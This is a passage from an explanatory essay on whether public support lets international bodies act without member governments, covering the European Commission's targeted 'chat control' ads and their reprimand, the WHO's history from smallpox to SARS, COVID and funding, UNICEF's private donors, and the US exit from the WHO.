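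The Commission has continued to use citizens' panels for narrower questions. In 2022–23 it asked about 150 randomly chosen people how to reduce food waste, then proposed binding targets, which governments and the Parliament adopted in 2025. It also succeeded in reducing the charges for using a mobile phone abroad, which the EU capped in 2007 and mostly abolished in 2017. Travellers could see the savings on their bills, and the policy's popularity may have helped the Commission overcome resistance from phone companies. But governments approved each step, so public support helped to obtain their consent rather than replace it.

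### An elected Parliament

Direct elections to the European Parliament, which began in 1979, were an attempt to give citizens a real say in European decisions. If voters chose the people who passed European laws and supervised the Commission, European decisions would have their own authority, in addition to the authority they got from national governments.

The Parliament's powers have grown greatly since 1979, when it could do little more than give opinions on new laws. It now shares the final decision on most laws with national ministers in the Council, and it can reject a new Commission or dismiss a sitting one. Turnout in its elections nevertheless fell from 62 per cent in 1979 to 43 per cent in 2009 and 2014, before recovering to 51 per cent in 2019 and 2024.

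These averages are hard to compare over time because the EU grew from nine countries to as many as 28, and some of the newer members have low turnout in all elections. In 2024 turnout ranged from 21 per cent in Croatia to 89 per cent in Belgium, where voting is compulsory. A bigger difficulty is what people vote about. *Nine Second-Order National Elections* (1980), by Karlheinz Reif and Hermann Schmitt, described the first European election as a set of national contests with less at stake. Many people stayed at home, and others used their vote to punish their own government. Members of the Parliament elected in this way have a real mandate, but it is hard to say what voters elected them to do.

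The elections have nevertheless made governments yield at least once. Before the 2014 vote, the main European party groups each named a candidate for president of the Commission and said that the winner should get the job. National leaders have the right to make the nomination, and several disliked this arrangement. But the centre-right came first, and after criticism in the German press, the chancellor, Angela Merkel, firmly backed its candidate, Juncker. The leaders then nominated him over the objections of Britain and Hungary.

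The leaders did not repeat this concession in 2019. They passed over all the parties' candidates and chose Ursula von der Leyen, whom the Parliament narrowly approved. Public backing of this kind can evidently influence governments while enough of them are undecided, but they still make the decision.

An elected parliament may also oppose the Commission, as one did over the proposal for which the Commission tried most directly to win over a reluctant country's public.

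### Advertising to the Dutch

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a law against the sexual abuse of children online. It would have let national authorities order messaging services to search users' messages for abuse images and for adults trying to groom children, including end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. One way to search such messages is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks the content before encrypting it. Opponents called the proposal "chat control".

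Many governments had doubts. Most EU laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's people, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Netherlands has about 4 per cent of the population. If countries with 37 per cent of the EU's people, including the Netherlands, were blocking a law, a Dutch switch to voting in favour could be enough to pass it.

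Several governments asked for changes at a meeting on 14 September 2023, according to Commsrisk, a trade blog. Geese (2023) wrote in *My Parliamentary Questions to the EU Commission on lobbying and microtargeting practices* that the Council then postponed its vote because enough countries opposed the text to block it.

The next day, the Commission's home affairs department began advertising the proposal on X (formerly Twitter). PPC Land, which covers the advertising industry, reports that the campaign aimed at Dutch speakers in the Netherlands ran until 28 September and that X showed the ads more than 600,000 times. According to a written question published by the European Parliament (2023), ads also ran in Sweden, Belgium, Finland, Slovenia, Portugal and Czechia.

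The ads showed emotive pictures of children alongside adults who might be predators, with the sound of a ticking clock to suggest that time was running out. In a Dutch ad, the Commission cited its own polling to claim that 95 per cent of Dutch people thought detecting child abuse online was at least as important as their right to online privacy. Critics called the figure misleading because respondents had not heard about the drawbacks of scanning private messages. Someone could value both child protection and privacy and still object to this law.

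The Commission also excluded X users from the ads' audience if they showed an interest in terms such as "brexit", "Christian", "Marine Le Pen" (a French far-right politician) and "Alternative für Deutschland" (a German far-right party).

Danny Mekić, a Dutch jurist and technologist, made the campaign widely known. In *Undermining democracy*, an article for the newspaper de Volkskrant, Mekić (2023) accused the Commission of trying to sway public opinion with disinformation and illegal ads.

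### The complaint and the finding

In November 2023 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb took the case to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that checks whether EU institutions obey data protection law. Its legal complaint was that the Commission had selected its audience using information about people's political opinions and religious beliefs, which the law forbids without a special justification such as their explicit consent. Noyb also made a political accusation, that the Commission had tried to influence opinion in countries such as the Netherlands to undermine their governments' positions in the Council.

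The Commission told Jones that it was reviewing the campaign (*EU Commission faces complaint over microtargeted adverts on child sexual abuse bill*). Heise's *Advertising for chat control* reports that the Commission's home affairs department later defended the targeting to the supervisor, saying that it wanted to spend a limited budget efficiently and believed the EU treaties allowed it to inform the public about its proposals.

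On 13 December 2024, the supervisor found that the Commission had processed sensitive personal data without a valid legal basis, and that a general power to inform the public did not cover political advertising targeted in this way. It reprimanded the Commission but, according to noyb, thought a fine unnecessary because the campaign had already stopped.

The decision did not settle noyb's accusation that the Commission wanted to "flip" the Netherlands. That is noyb's interpretation, though the timing and the choice of country make it plausible. A data protection authority can decide whether the Commission may use people's political views to select an audience, but whether the Commission may campaign against a member government's position is a constitutional question. That question would have been just as serious if the campaign had been shown to every adult in the Netherlands.

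The Commission can reasonably defend addressing citizens directly, because its job is to propose laws and citizens can hardly debate a proposal that nobody explains to them. National ministers also make their case to the public, often by criticizing the Commission. But Dutch voters cannot remove the Commission as they can their own ministers. The Commission also hid the ads from people it expected to disagree, so it did not start an open debate.

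### What became of the proposal

In autumn 2024 the Dutch government told parliament that it still had concerns about privacy and digital security and would abstain, knowing that this counted as withholding support, according to a document on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications site. That November, after a motion in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, it promised not to support any proposal for compulsory detection in all citizens' private communications. TechRadar's *Targeting citizens based on their political views is illegal* reports that the proposal again failed to win enough support in the Council on 12 December 2024, the day before the supervisor's decision.

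The proposal eventually moved towards the Dutch position. By November 2025 Denmark, chairing the Council, had removed compulsory detection from the text, as ministers explained in *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The Dutch government still planned to abstain, and *Motie van het lid Van Houwelingen* (Van Houwelingen, 2025) asked it to vote against. The Council agreed its position the next day. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) thought the new text would still press companies to scan messages "voluntarily".

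The Parliament had also rejected the Commission's original plan. Its members want a judge to approve each search, and searches to cover only particular users and images that the authorities already know (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Most EU governments want companies to be free to scan more widely.

Temporary rules already allow companies to voluntarily scan unencrypted messages. They lapsed in spring 2026, and the EU revived them in July. They now run until 3 April 2028, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

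In early December 2026 the permanent law was still under negotiation, with talks due to finish on 8 December. The negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out of it. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that German lawyers have warned about a new proposal by Ireland, the Council's current chair. The proposal would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, which might let companies check messages on people's phones.

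The Commission may therefore get permanent voluntary scanning, and possibly orders to search suspects' messages, but it has had to give up the general obligation it advertised. The ads ran for two weeks, and no published survey measured whether they changed anyone's mind, so nobody can say how much they contributed to this outcome. The Netherlands objected before the campaign and might have kept objecting whatever the Commission did.

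The case is also a weak test of output legitimacy, because the Commission was advertising a promised benefit, and the law had not yet led to the rescue of any Dutch child. A body that had already cured people could advertise actual results, but it would face the same Dutch constitutional arrangements. The government answered to a parliament that had told it to refuse, so even if the campaign had won over most of the public, parliament would also have had to change its mind.

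### Why higher trust has not become power

Despite these failures, more Europeans trust the EU than trust their own governments. In the Commission's Eurobarometer survey of spring 2025, 52 per cent said they tended to trust the EU, the highest share since 2007. A little over a third said the same of their national government.

In the European Parliament's Eurobarometer, published in July 2026, 74 per cent of respondents thought their country benefited from EU membership, and 68 per cent wanted the EU to do more to protect citizens from crises and security risks. Népszava's *Eurobarométer* (2026) reports that 75 per cent considered the EU a point of stability in a turbulent world. In Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government had campaigned against the EU for years, 80 per cent did.

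People do not seem to think the EU is performing especially well. *Európania strácajú vieru v Úniu* (Sládek 2026) describes a poll for the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in which seven in ten respondents viewed developments in the EU negatively. Although 74 per cent doubted that Europe would cope well with its security and economic challenges, most did not want less EU. This looks like Easton's diffuse support, the attachment that survives disappointing results, but it may only mean that people can't think of a better alternative.

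The gap in trust between the EU and national governments doesn't mean that people would side with the EU in a dispute. Many of those who trust the EU also trust their national government, and the regional aid improved opinion of both. Someone who distrusts the current prime minister may still want the next one to keep a veto over taxes. The surveys also measure trust in the EU as a whole, which includes the national governments in the Council. A Dutch person who trusts the EU may do so partly because ministers can stop the Commission from reading private messages.

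Even if the public sided with the Commission, voters would have no way to give it power. A rise in trust from 42 to 52 per cent does not change how EU laws are passed or enforced. Governments and the Parliament must still pass the laws the Commission proposes, and taxation and most foreign policy need every government's agreement. If a country disobeys, the Commission can take it to court and ask for fines, but it relies on national officials to carry out the rules.

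The Commission has gained powers mostly when governments decided they needed it to have them. In 2020, national leaders were worried about their economies during the covid pandemic and let the Commission borrow up to €750 billion for a recovery fund, far more than it had ever borrowed before. Every member state had to ratify the decision that allowed the borrowing. Public goodwill may have made agreement easier, as it may have with phone charges.

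People who want to change EU law seem to understand that the decision lies with national governments. In October 2026, four Dutch child-protection groups began a campaign for compulsory scanning of messages, including encrypted ones. Security.NL's *Nederlandse organisaties starten campagne voor invoering van chatcontrole* (2026) reports that they directed it at the Dutch justice minister. On 1 December, German opponents of the proposal sent an open letter to their own justice minister.

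## What has the World Health Organization gained by appealing to the public?

Unlike the European Commission in its Dutch campaign, the WHO can cite results it has already achieved, including the eradication of smallpox, which used to kill millions of people. Its history is therefore a fairer test of whether good results can allow an international body to act without its member governments' consent.

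### What the WHO needs from governments

Governments control the WHO through the World Health Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The Assembly meets once a year, chooses the Director-General, sets the organisation's priorities and approves its budget (KFF, *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*, 2026).

The WHO gets its money from assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are compulsory dues that depend mainly on the size of a country's economy. Voluntary contributions are extra money from governments and other donors, who usually choose what it is for. KFF puts voluntary contributions at $5.9 billion in 2024–25, or 83 per cent of the WHO's revenue.

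Voluntary contributions to WHO do not necessarily come from the public. According to WHO's *Current state*, member states directly provide nearly 60 per cent of the budget through dues and gifts. Another 14 per cent comes from organisations that governments largely fund, such as development banks, and nearly 10 per cent from charitable foundations, mainly the Gates Foundation.

During an outbreak, the WHO also depends on the affected government for visas, patient samples and case numbers, because it has no right to send its experts across a border.

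### Smallpox and the limits of prestige

When the WHO began its intensive campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

Governments nearly declined to pay for smallpox eradication. The World Health Assembly adopted the goal in 1959 at the Soviet Union's urging, but members gave it little money, and in 1966 they approved a proper budget with only two votes more than required. The official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), by Frank Fenner and colleagues, puts the cost of the intensive campaign at about $300 million. Countries that had the disease paid about two-thirds, and foreign aid covered the rest.

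The smallpox eradication campaign in South Asia depended on the public's help. Villagers told search teams about new cases, sometimes for a cash reward, and the teams then vaccinated everyone nearby. But some people refused vaccination. *Intimidation, Coercion and Resistance in the Final Stages of the South Asian Smallpox Eradication Campaign* (Greenough, 1995) describes how WHO doctors and their local colleagues vaccinated some of them by force. The doctors could override individuals because they had the government's backing.

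The smallpox campaign could do much less where a government was unwilling to cooperate. Iran did not officially report an outbreak that began in 1970, and the WHO's rules at the time relied on official reports. Smallpox spread to Iraq and Syria, and in 1972 a pilgrim carried it from Iraq to Yugoslavia, where 35 people died.

Eradicating smallpox brought the WHO great prestige but no independence, and any gratitude the public felt did not protect its budget. *The World Health Organization and the Transition From "International" to "Global" Public Health* (Brown, Cueto and Fee, 2006) reports that the Assembly voted to freeze the organisation's budget in 1982, two years after celebrating the end of smallpox. In 1985 the United States withheld its dues, partly because American drug companies objected to the WHO's programme on essential medicines. Governments were also restricting the budgets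 of other UN agencies in those years, so the freeze was not a judgement on the WHO's work.

The WHO's prestige did not secure access for later campaigns either. In 2003 the government of Kano, a state in northern Nigeria, suspended polio vaccination after religious and political leaders claimed that the vaccine could make girls infertile. It allowed vaccination to resume about eleven months later, after long negotiations and tests of the vaccine. By then polio was spreading from northern Nigeria to countries that had been free of it.

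### The campaign against baby milk advertising

The public played a more political part in the dispute over baby milk. In the 1970s, campaigners accused Nestlé and other companies of persuading mothers in poor countries to give up breastfeeding. Many of these mothers had only dirty water to mix with the powdered milk, or diluted it too much to save money, and their babies fell ill. The British charity War on Want published the pamphlet *The Baby Killer* in 1974, and American activists began a boycott of Nestlé in 1977.

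The WHO and UNICEF, the UN's children's fund, took up the issue and held a meeting in Geneva in October 1979. Campaign groups and companies sat alongside government delegates, which was unusual at the time. Kathryn Sikkink (1986), in *Codes of Conduct for Transnational Corporations*, gives the activists much of the credit for the code that followed, under which companies should not advertise breast-milk substitutes to the public or give mothers free samples.

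The Reagan administration opposed the code as a restriction on trade and free speech. In May 1981 the Assembly adopted it anyway, by 118 votes to 1, with three abstentions. The United States, the WHO's biggest contributor, cast the only vote against it.

Public pressure helped the WHO win the consent of 118 governments, so it did not substitute for their consent. The Assembly's rules then allowed that majority to ignore a powerful member's objection. The outcome might have been different if each country had a veto. The Assembly adopted the code as a recommendation, partly in the hope of winning American support, so no government had to obey it.

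The boycott had a more direct effect on Nestlé, which agreed in 1984 to follow the code. Consumers could put pressure on a company without any government's permission by buying something else, but they could not write the code into law. A 2024 report by the WHO, UNICEF and the campaigners' network found that about three-quarters of countries had put at least part of the code into law, but only about one in six had laws that closely matched it. The United States, which had voted against the code in 1981, joined a consensus in support of it in 1994, under a different president.

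### How the WHO acted alone on SARS

The WHO went furthest in acting without governments' permission in 2003, during the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). The disease had appeared in Guangdong, China, in November 2002. On 10 February 2003, the WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange contagious disease that had reportedly killed more than 100 people there in a week. Similar reports were circulating online. The WHO asked the Chinese government about the reports, and it replied the next day that there had been 305 cases and five deaths.

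At the time, the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how countries report outbreaks, covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They did not require China to report SARS, and they gave the WHO no clear authority to warn the world about it. The WHO still issued a global alert on 12 March and, on 2 April, advised people to postpone all but essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong, the most restrictive travel advice it had ever given. Its Director-General, the former Norwegian prime minister Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticised China for its lack of openness.

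On 23 April the WHO extended the advice to Beijing, the Chinese province of Shanxi, and Toronto. Canada protested that it had the outbreak under control and that the advice would do great economic damage. Ontario's health minister flew to Geneva to argue the case, and the WHO withdrew the advice for Toronto a week after issuing it. The WHO said the outbreak there had shrunk and Canada had promised better screening of departing passengers, so it is hard to tell how much the protest achieved.

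Ordinary people helped the WHO by supplying information that a government was holding back and by not travelling to affected places. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon in Beijing, told journalists in April that the city's hospitals had far more patients than officials admitted. Less than two weeks later, the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's official count from 37 cases to more than 300. Visitor numbers in Hong Kong fell by about two-thirds, though many people would have cancelled out of fear whatever the WHO advised.

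This is an example of material substitution, in which citizens supply what a government withholds. People can send an email or cancel a flight without a government's permission, but the WHO's experts had to wait for China's permission to visit Guangdong. They received it only in early April, after the disease had reached several other countries.

It is less clear that public support protected the WHO from retaliation. People followed its advice because they were afraid of SARS, and they could do so without any particular attachment to the organisation. Most governments also had their own reason to tolerate what it had done, since they were not the subject of a warning and wanted to know about dangerous outbreaks elsewhere. In May 2003, during the epidemic, governments in the Assembly approved what the WHO had already done by asking the Director-General to take unofficial reports into account.

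### Did the 2005 regulations widen or limit these powers?

Governments did both when they revised the International Health Regulations in 2005. The new version covers any event that could become an international health emergency, whatever the disease. It made much of what the WHO had done in 2003 lawful but attached conditions:

| What the WHO may do | Condition |
|---|---|
| Use reports from unofficial sources | It must consult the country concerned and try to verify them before acting on them |
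| Share information about an outbreak with other countries when the affected country refuses to cooperate | The size of the risk must justify it |
| Declare an international emergency even if the affected country disagrees | The Director-General must first consult that country and hear a committee of experts |
| Recommend measures on travel and trade | The advice is not binding, and it expires after three months unless the WHO renews it |

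Brundtland did not have to consult such a committee before she warned people against travelling to Toronto. The revised regulations also say that the committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country, so that country can be heard but has no veto.

*WHO Decides on the Exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen 2014) argues that the revision made permanent the emergency powers the WHO had assumed during SARS. This is true of the power to gather information and raise the alarm, which was a considerable gain. But governments did not give the WHO a right to enter a country or to punish one that ignores its advice.

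### Talking to the world about COVID-19

The WHO tested the value of these powers when COVID-19 appeared. It declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and soon held press conferences almost daily. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, became one of the best-known officials in the world, and the WHO reached more people directly than Brundtland could have in 2003.

The WHO's public statements sometimes helped a government's critics. On 12 March 2020, Britain stopped testing most people with symptoms who were not in hospital. Four days later, Tedros urged all countries to "test, test, test". British journalists and opposition politicians took up the phrase, and in early April the government set a target of 100,000 tests a day. The WHO's appeal may have added to the pressure for more testing, but British scientists and health workers were also demanding it, and the government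 had been short of laboratory capacity.

Where governments had strong reasons to refuse, publicity achieved very little:

- **Travel.** The WHO advised against travel restrictions early in the pandemic. Nearly every country imposed them.
- **Booster doses.** In August 2021 Tedros asked rich countries to delay third vaccine doses until more people in poor countries had received a first. Israel carried on with its programme, and the United States announced one two weeks later.
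- **The origin of the virus.** A WHO-led team visited Wuhan in early 2021, after a delay over entry permits that Tedros publicly criticised. In July, China rejected the WHO's plan for a second study, which included audits of laboratories.

The WHO asked people in rich countries to give up booster doses for strangers. Many of them wanted the boosters, so their governments had little to fear from refusing the request. Scientists and governments around the world supported the investigation in Wuhan, but none of them could get investigators into a Chinese laboratory.

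Member states later negotiated a new pandemic agreement. KFF reports that 124 voted for it in May 2025 and eleven abstained. The text explicitly denies the WHO any authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or compulsory vaccination. The WHO had never had these powers, but many people had come to believe it was seeking them. Its greater public profile had made it an object of suspicion as well as a source of advice.

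### How much did the public give?

People also sent money. When the pandemic began, the WHO had no channel for gifts from ordinary people, according to the WHO Foundation's *COVID-19 Solidarity Response Fund Final Report*. The UN Foundation and a Swiss charity helped it set up the Solidarity Response Fund in March 2020. By the end of 2021, the fund had raised $256 million from 675,700 donors, including companies and foundations. It allocated $182.4 million to the WHO and the rest to partners such as UNICEF.

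That response was impressive, but small compared with what governments paid. The WHO's share equalled about 3 per cent of the $5.8 billion budget the Assembly originally approved for 2020–21, and a smaller percentage of what the WHO received in those two years. The United States alone contributed $816 million in its most generous recent year.

Donations also fell quickly. The fund passed $200 million on 18 April 2020, five weeks after its launch, but took another twenty months to raise the remaining $56 million. Only about $13 million of the total arrived after March 2021, although the pandemic was far from over. People gave most when they were newly frightened, so donations like these are not a reliable way to pay salaries.

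Later appeals did much worse. Gavi's *Go Give One campaign gives public opportunity* (2021) announced a plan for 50 million people to pay for COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries at $7 a dose, which would have raised $350 million. The campaign raised a little over $19 million, according to the fundraising page *World Health Organization Foundation*.

In early 2025, after the United States announced it would leave the WHO, WHO employee Tania Cernuschi started an appeal called "One Dollar, One World". The WHO Foundation's *How a WHO Staff Member Turned the US Withdrawal into an Act* gives the appeal's goal as $1 billion from a billion people. In the appeal's first weeks, allAfrica reported that nearly 5,000 people had joined. Joanne Liu, a former head of Doctors Without Borders, told TRT World's *Charity sans frontiers* that such a campaign would have no lasting effect unless people kept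 giving.

The WHO Foundation, a Swiss charity set up in 2020 to raise private money for the WHO, was supposed to provide steadier support. According to its *Transparency & Independence* page, its donors contribute less than 0.5 per cent of the WHO's annual budget. The foundation has pledged $50 million for 2025–28, less than 1 per cent of the $7.1 billion that the WHO set out to raise from donors for those years.

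Much of the WHO Foundation's early income never reached the WHO. The foundation had disclosed $82.8 million in donations by the end of 2023, and donors had given just under $40 million of that for its own running costs (Maani, Adrion and Collin, *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*, 2025).

The money is also not mainly a sign of support from ordinary people. The largest commitments in 2024 came from drug companies such as Sanofi, Boehringer Ingelheim and Novo Nordisk and from a philanthropic fund for young people's mental health, according to the WHO Foundation's *Annual Report 2024*. These donors have interests of their own. Maani and colleagues point out that Meta, which owns Facebook, paid for work in the WHO's communications and digital health departments while facing criticism for spreading health misinformation. The foundation also accepted an early donation from Nestlé, the target of the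 baby milk boycott, and refused further ones after campaigners objected.

Maani and colleagues found that anonymous donors had given 62 per cent of the money. The foundation now puts the anonymous share at about 5 per cent for 2021–24. It has since named several of the anonymous donors, including the largest, the Hans Wilsdorf Foundation, and denies that any donor influences the WHO's policies. But a body that replaced government money with gifts like these would have to answer to companies and rich foundations, which voters control even less than they control ministers.

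When the WHO lost American funding, other governments helped more than the public did. They had already agreed to raise their dues by 20 per cent for 2024–25, and they approved another 20 per cent rise for 2026–27. Tedros said the higher dues had spared the organisation a worse financial shock, according to PINA's *Global health systems at risk as funding cuts bite, warns WHO* (2026). The WHO still cut almost 3,000 posts, or 22 per cent of its staff, in the first half of 2025.

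### UNICEF's ten million donors

UNICEF raises far more than the WHO, so the WHO's poor results do not prove that people won't pay for an international body. UNICEF's national committees, which are independent charities in more than 30 mostly rich countries, raised $1.84 billion for it in 2025, according to *Private Fundraising & Partnerships* (Haddad Mardini, 2026), and UNICEF had more than 10 million individual supporters. That amount would cover well over half of the WHO's planned spending for a year.

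UNICEF is better placed than the WHO to raise money from the public. Its first national committees date from the 1940s, while the WHO began asking the public for money only in 2020. UNICEF also gives children direct help that donors can easily picture, such as vaccines and clean water. The WHO mostly sets standards, advises ministries and coordinates other organisations, and KFF notes that it does not generally pay for health services itself. The WHO might raise much more if it spent decades building a network of donors, but it would still have less direct help to show them.

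Even with all these donors, UNICEF gets most of its money from governments and the organisations they fund. UNICEF's *Funding Compendium 2025* gives its total income as $8.08 billion, of which 69 per cent came from the public sector and 27 per cent from private donors. The United States was its largest public donor, at $743 million.

Private donors matter most to UNICEF's core funds, which it can spend as it chooses. In a paper for its governing board, UNICEF (2026) reports that private money made up 54 per cent of these funds in 2025, and that individuals gave about nine-tenths of that money. For the first time, the five largest contributors to these funds were all national committees. Japan's committee gave $130 million, about twice as much as the German government, the largest state contributor.

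This gives UNICEF some freedom from donor governments, which attach conditions to most of their money. In Myanmar, for example, core funds paid to teach more than 410,000 people about the danger of landmines and other explosives. UNICEF could do this without first finding a government willing to pay for it.

Private giving to UNICEF did not fully make up for the government funding it lost in 2025. Government contributions to its core funds fell by 31 per cent, or roughly $160 million, while private contributions rose by about $90 million. UNICEF concluded that a wider range of donors "cannot substitute for robust public sector core funding". Governments also provided or channelled 92 per cent of its money for emergencies, so it would have to abandon most of its work in wars and disasters if it relied on the public alone.

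Private donations may make it easier for governments to pay less. Social Watch's *Private Sector Financing of UN Funds and Programmes* argues that private fundraising obscures what member states have promised to contribute. There is little sign that private fundraising caused the cuts of 2025, since rich countries' foreign aid as a whole fell by 23 per cent that year.

Individual donors have not gained control of UNICEF either. It answers to an Executive Board of 36 governments, and the UN Secretary-General appoints its head in consultation with that board. All eight heads appointed between 1947 and 2022 were Americans. Even people who give every month have no vote on the budget or on who runs the organisation, although they can stop giving.

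UNICEF also needs the consent of the countries where it works, most of which are not home to its donors. In September 2021, during the war in Tigray, Ethiopia accused seven senior UN officials of meddling in its internal affairs and gave them 72 hours to leave. One of them headed UNICEF's work in the country.

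## When a public backs an international body and its government does not, who prevails?

When Ethiopia expelled the UN officials, the families they served had no way to overturn the order. People who want to keep an international body must persuade their government to change its position or get another institution to overrule it. In a democracy, they can try through elections, referendums, the legislature, organised groups and the courts.

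### How public support can bind a government

When a government is leaving an international body, voters can elect a new government that wants to stay. The United States began to leave the WHO in 2020, and Joe Biden cancelled the exit when he took office in January 2021, before it took effect. But each voter has only one vote for everything a government does, and few will base it on an international body. Leaders who cannot run again also have less to fear from voters. Guatemala's constitution barred Jimmy Morales from a second term, and the American constitution bars Donald Trump from a third, though their parties still have to face the voters.

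A referendum lets voters decide on membership separately from other issues. But a government that wants to leave an international body has little reason to hold a vote that might stop it. Switzerland is unusual because 100,000 citizens can force a national vote on changing the constitution. Swiss citizens used this right to bring about the 2002 vote that took their country into the UN, although the government also wanted to join. The United States has no national referendums.

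Legislatures can keep funding a body that ministers dislike, or refuse to approve an exit from it. They are most likely to do so when the opposition controls them. Organised groups, such as doctors' associations, charities and companies, can press politicians for years on a subject that most voters forget within weeks.

Courts can stop a government that has broken the rules for leaving an international body. In February 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not take the country out of the International Criminal Court (ICC) without parliament's approval, and the government revoked its notice the following month. American judges have been more reluctant to intervene. When members of Congress challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding whether he had the power to end it. In both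 countries, the legal question is who has the power to withdraw, and a body's popularity has no bearing on that.

### How American agencies got their way

The best case that support can bind politicians comes from the history of domestic government agencies. Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, studied three American departments between the 1860s and the 1920s. He says an agency has autonomy when its officials do what they want and politicians defer to them despite preferring something else. An international body would need very similar deference from a hostile government.

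In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Department of Agriculture, wanted control of the national forest reserves, which the Department of the Interior ran. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed this and had called Pinchot's bureau "a cheat and a fraud" two years earlier. Pinchot publicised the bureau's achievements and convinced much of the press that no one else had its expertise. He also built a coalition that included women's clubs, conservationists, western ranchers and the National Board of Trade. Congress transferred the forests to his department. Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the law did not mention, and Cannon's allies objected but could not stop him.

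A year later, Harvey Wiley, the same department's chief chemist, won a national food and drug safety law after campaigning for twenty years. More than a hundred organisations supported it, including the American Medical Association and the Women's Christian Temperance Union. After the law passed, they continued to defend Wiley's bureau and defeated attempts to restrict its work.

Carpenter thinks that, besides being competent, such agencies had to offer something politicians could not easily get elsewhere and draw supporters from many groups, not a single party, class or region.

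Handing out benefits was not enough to win an agency independence. The Department of the Interior distributed billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans, and its policies helped men and women of every class in every state, yet Carpenter considers it perhaps the feeblest agency in American politics before the 1930s. It had to run the pensions as Republicans in Congress and the main veterans' organisation wanted. The money gave those politicians and veterans a strong interest in the pensions, but no reason to let the department make its own decisions.

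Even successful agencies remained vulnerable. President Taft dismissed Pinchot, the chief of the Forest Service, in 1910 after a public quarrel over managing federal land. The Forest Service kept the forests, so the support Pinchot had built protected the agency better than it protected him.

### What an international body lacks

Pinchot's supporters voted for the Congress that decided who would run the forests. An international body's supporters live in many countries, and most of them cannot vote against the government that opposes it. If a health body has 100 million admirers in Brazil, for example, they cannot vote against an American senator who opposes it.

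The agencies also needed only one legislature to act. Once Pinchot and Wiley had a majority in Congress and the president's signature, they had new legal powers that American courts would enforce. An international body that wants new powers usually needs many governments to agree, as the Commission does when it wants a treaty changed. A single government can leave without persuading the others.

Carpenter left the State Department and the armed forces out of the study, partly because the Constitution gives the president more authority in foreign policy. The theory is therefore not meant to cover foreign policy, including a president's decision whether to leave an international body.

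In *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), Ranjit Lall, a political economist at Oxford, uses data on 54 international bodies to argue that their formal rules give them little protection from interference by states, especially powerful ones. He argues that working closely with charities, companies, research organisations and other international bodies protects them better, because these partners can lobby governments, supply expertise and provide money that governments don't control. Partners give the most protection when they are numerous and varied and do a real share of the work.

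A body could plausibly build a coalition like Pinchot's this way. But Lall mainly explains how bodies keep their members from meddling in their work, and a government that has decided to leave no longer needs to meddle. The partners might still make leaving politically harder if enough of them have influence with the people who vote for that government.

### Most Americans with an opinion opposed leaving the WHO

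The American exit from the WHO is the clearest recent test. Trump ordered it on 20 January 2025. The next day, YouGov asked 3,475 adults about it (*Do you support or oppose the U.S. withdrawing*, 2025). Half opposed leaving, 29 per cent were in favour and the rest were not sure.

Opinion was much the same two months later, when Pew Research Center (2025) found that 52 per cent disapproved of leaving and 32 per cent approved. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 37 per cent of Americans strongly disapproving and 20 per cent strongly approving.

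The United States left the World Health Organization anyway on 22 January 2026, according to HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a joint announcement by the American health and state departments. It had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, which came to $278 million according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, and the State Department said it would not pay them. The Infectious Diseases Society of America, which represents specialist doctors, called the exit "shortsighted and misguided" and warned that the country would lose access to the network that tracks flu strains for each year's vaccine.

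In the same month, Trump ordered officials to stop taking part in or funding 66 more international organisations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) counts 31 UN entities among them. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that many of these had cost the United States nothing directly, because the UN pays for them from its core budget.

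Support for the WHO in the United States did not meet Carpenter's condition that it come from many different groups, at least across parties. Pew Research Center's *Americans Give Early Trump Foreign Policy Actions Mixed or Negative Reviews* found that 58 per cent of Republicans supported leaving the WHO, compared with 8 per cent of Democrats. The parties were already divided before the decision to leave. In April 2024, according to Pew's *4 facts about Americans’ views of the World Health Organization*, about eight in ten Democrats but only 38 per cent of Republicans thought that the country benefited from membership. That gap was wider than the one over the UN as a whole or NATO.

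The WHO may not have met Carpenter's other condition either. KFF reports that the Trump administration has been considering its own global system for detecting outbreaks, and has explored agreements with individual countries to get information about diseases. Such a system might work much worse than the WHO's, but a president who believes there is an alternative has less reason to put up with an organisation they dislike.

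### Did Republicans really want to leave?

Republican opposition to the WHO seems to have been fairly weak. In June 2025, University of Maryland researchers told 1,209 Americans what various UN agencies do and cost, and gave them arguments for and against taking part. *Bipartisan Majorities Oppose US Disengaging from UN Agencies*, from the Program for Public Consultation, reports that 79 per cent then favoured being part of the WHO, including 70 per cent of Republicans.

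The questions in the two surveys were different, so we can't say the briefing changed all of those Republicans' minds. Pew asked about something Trump had just done, and some Republicans may have answered out of support for him. In any case, hardly any voters get a balanced briefing before an election. They are much more likely to hear what their own party's leaders think.

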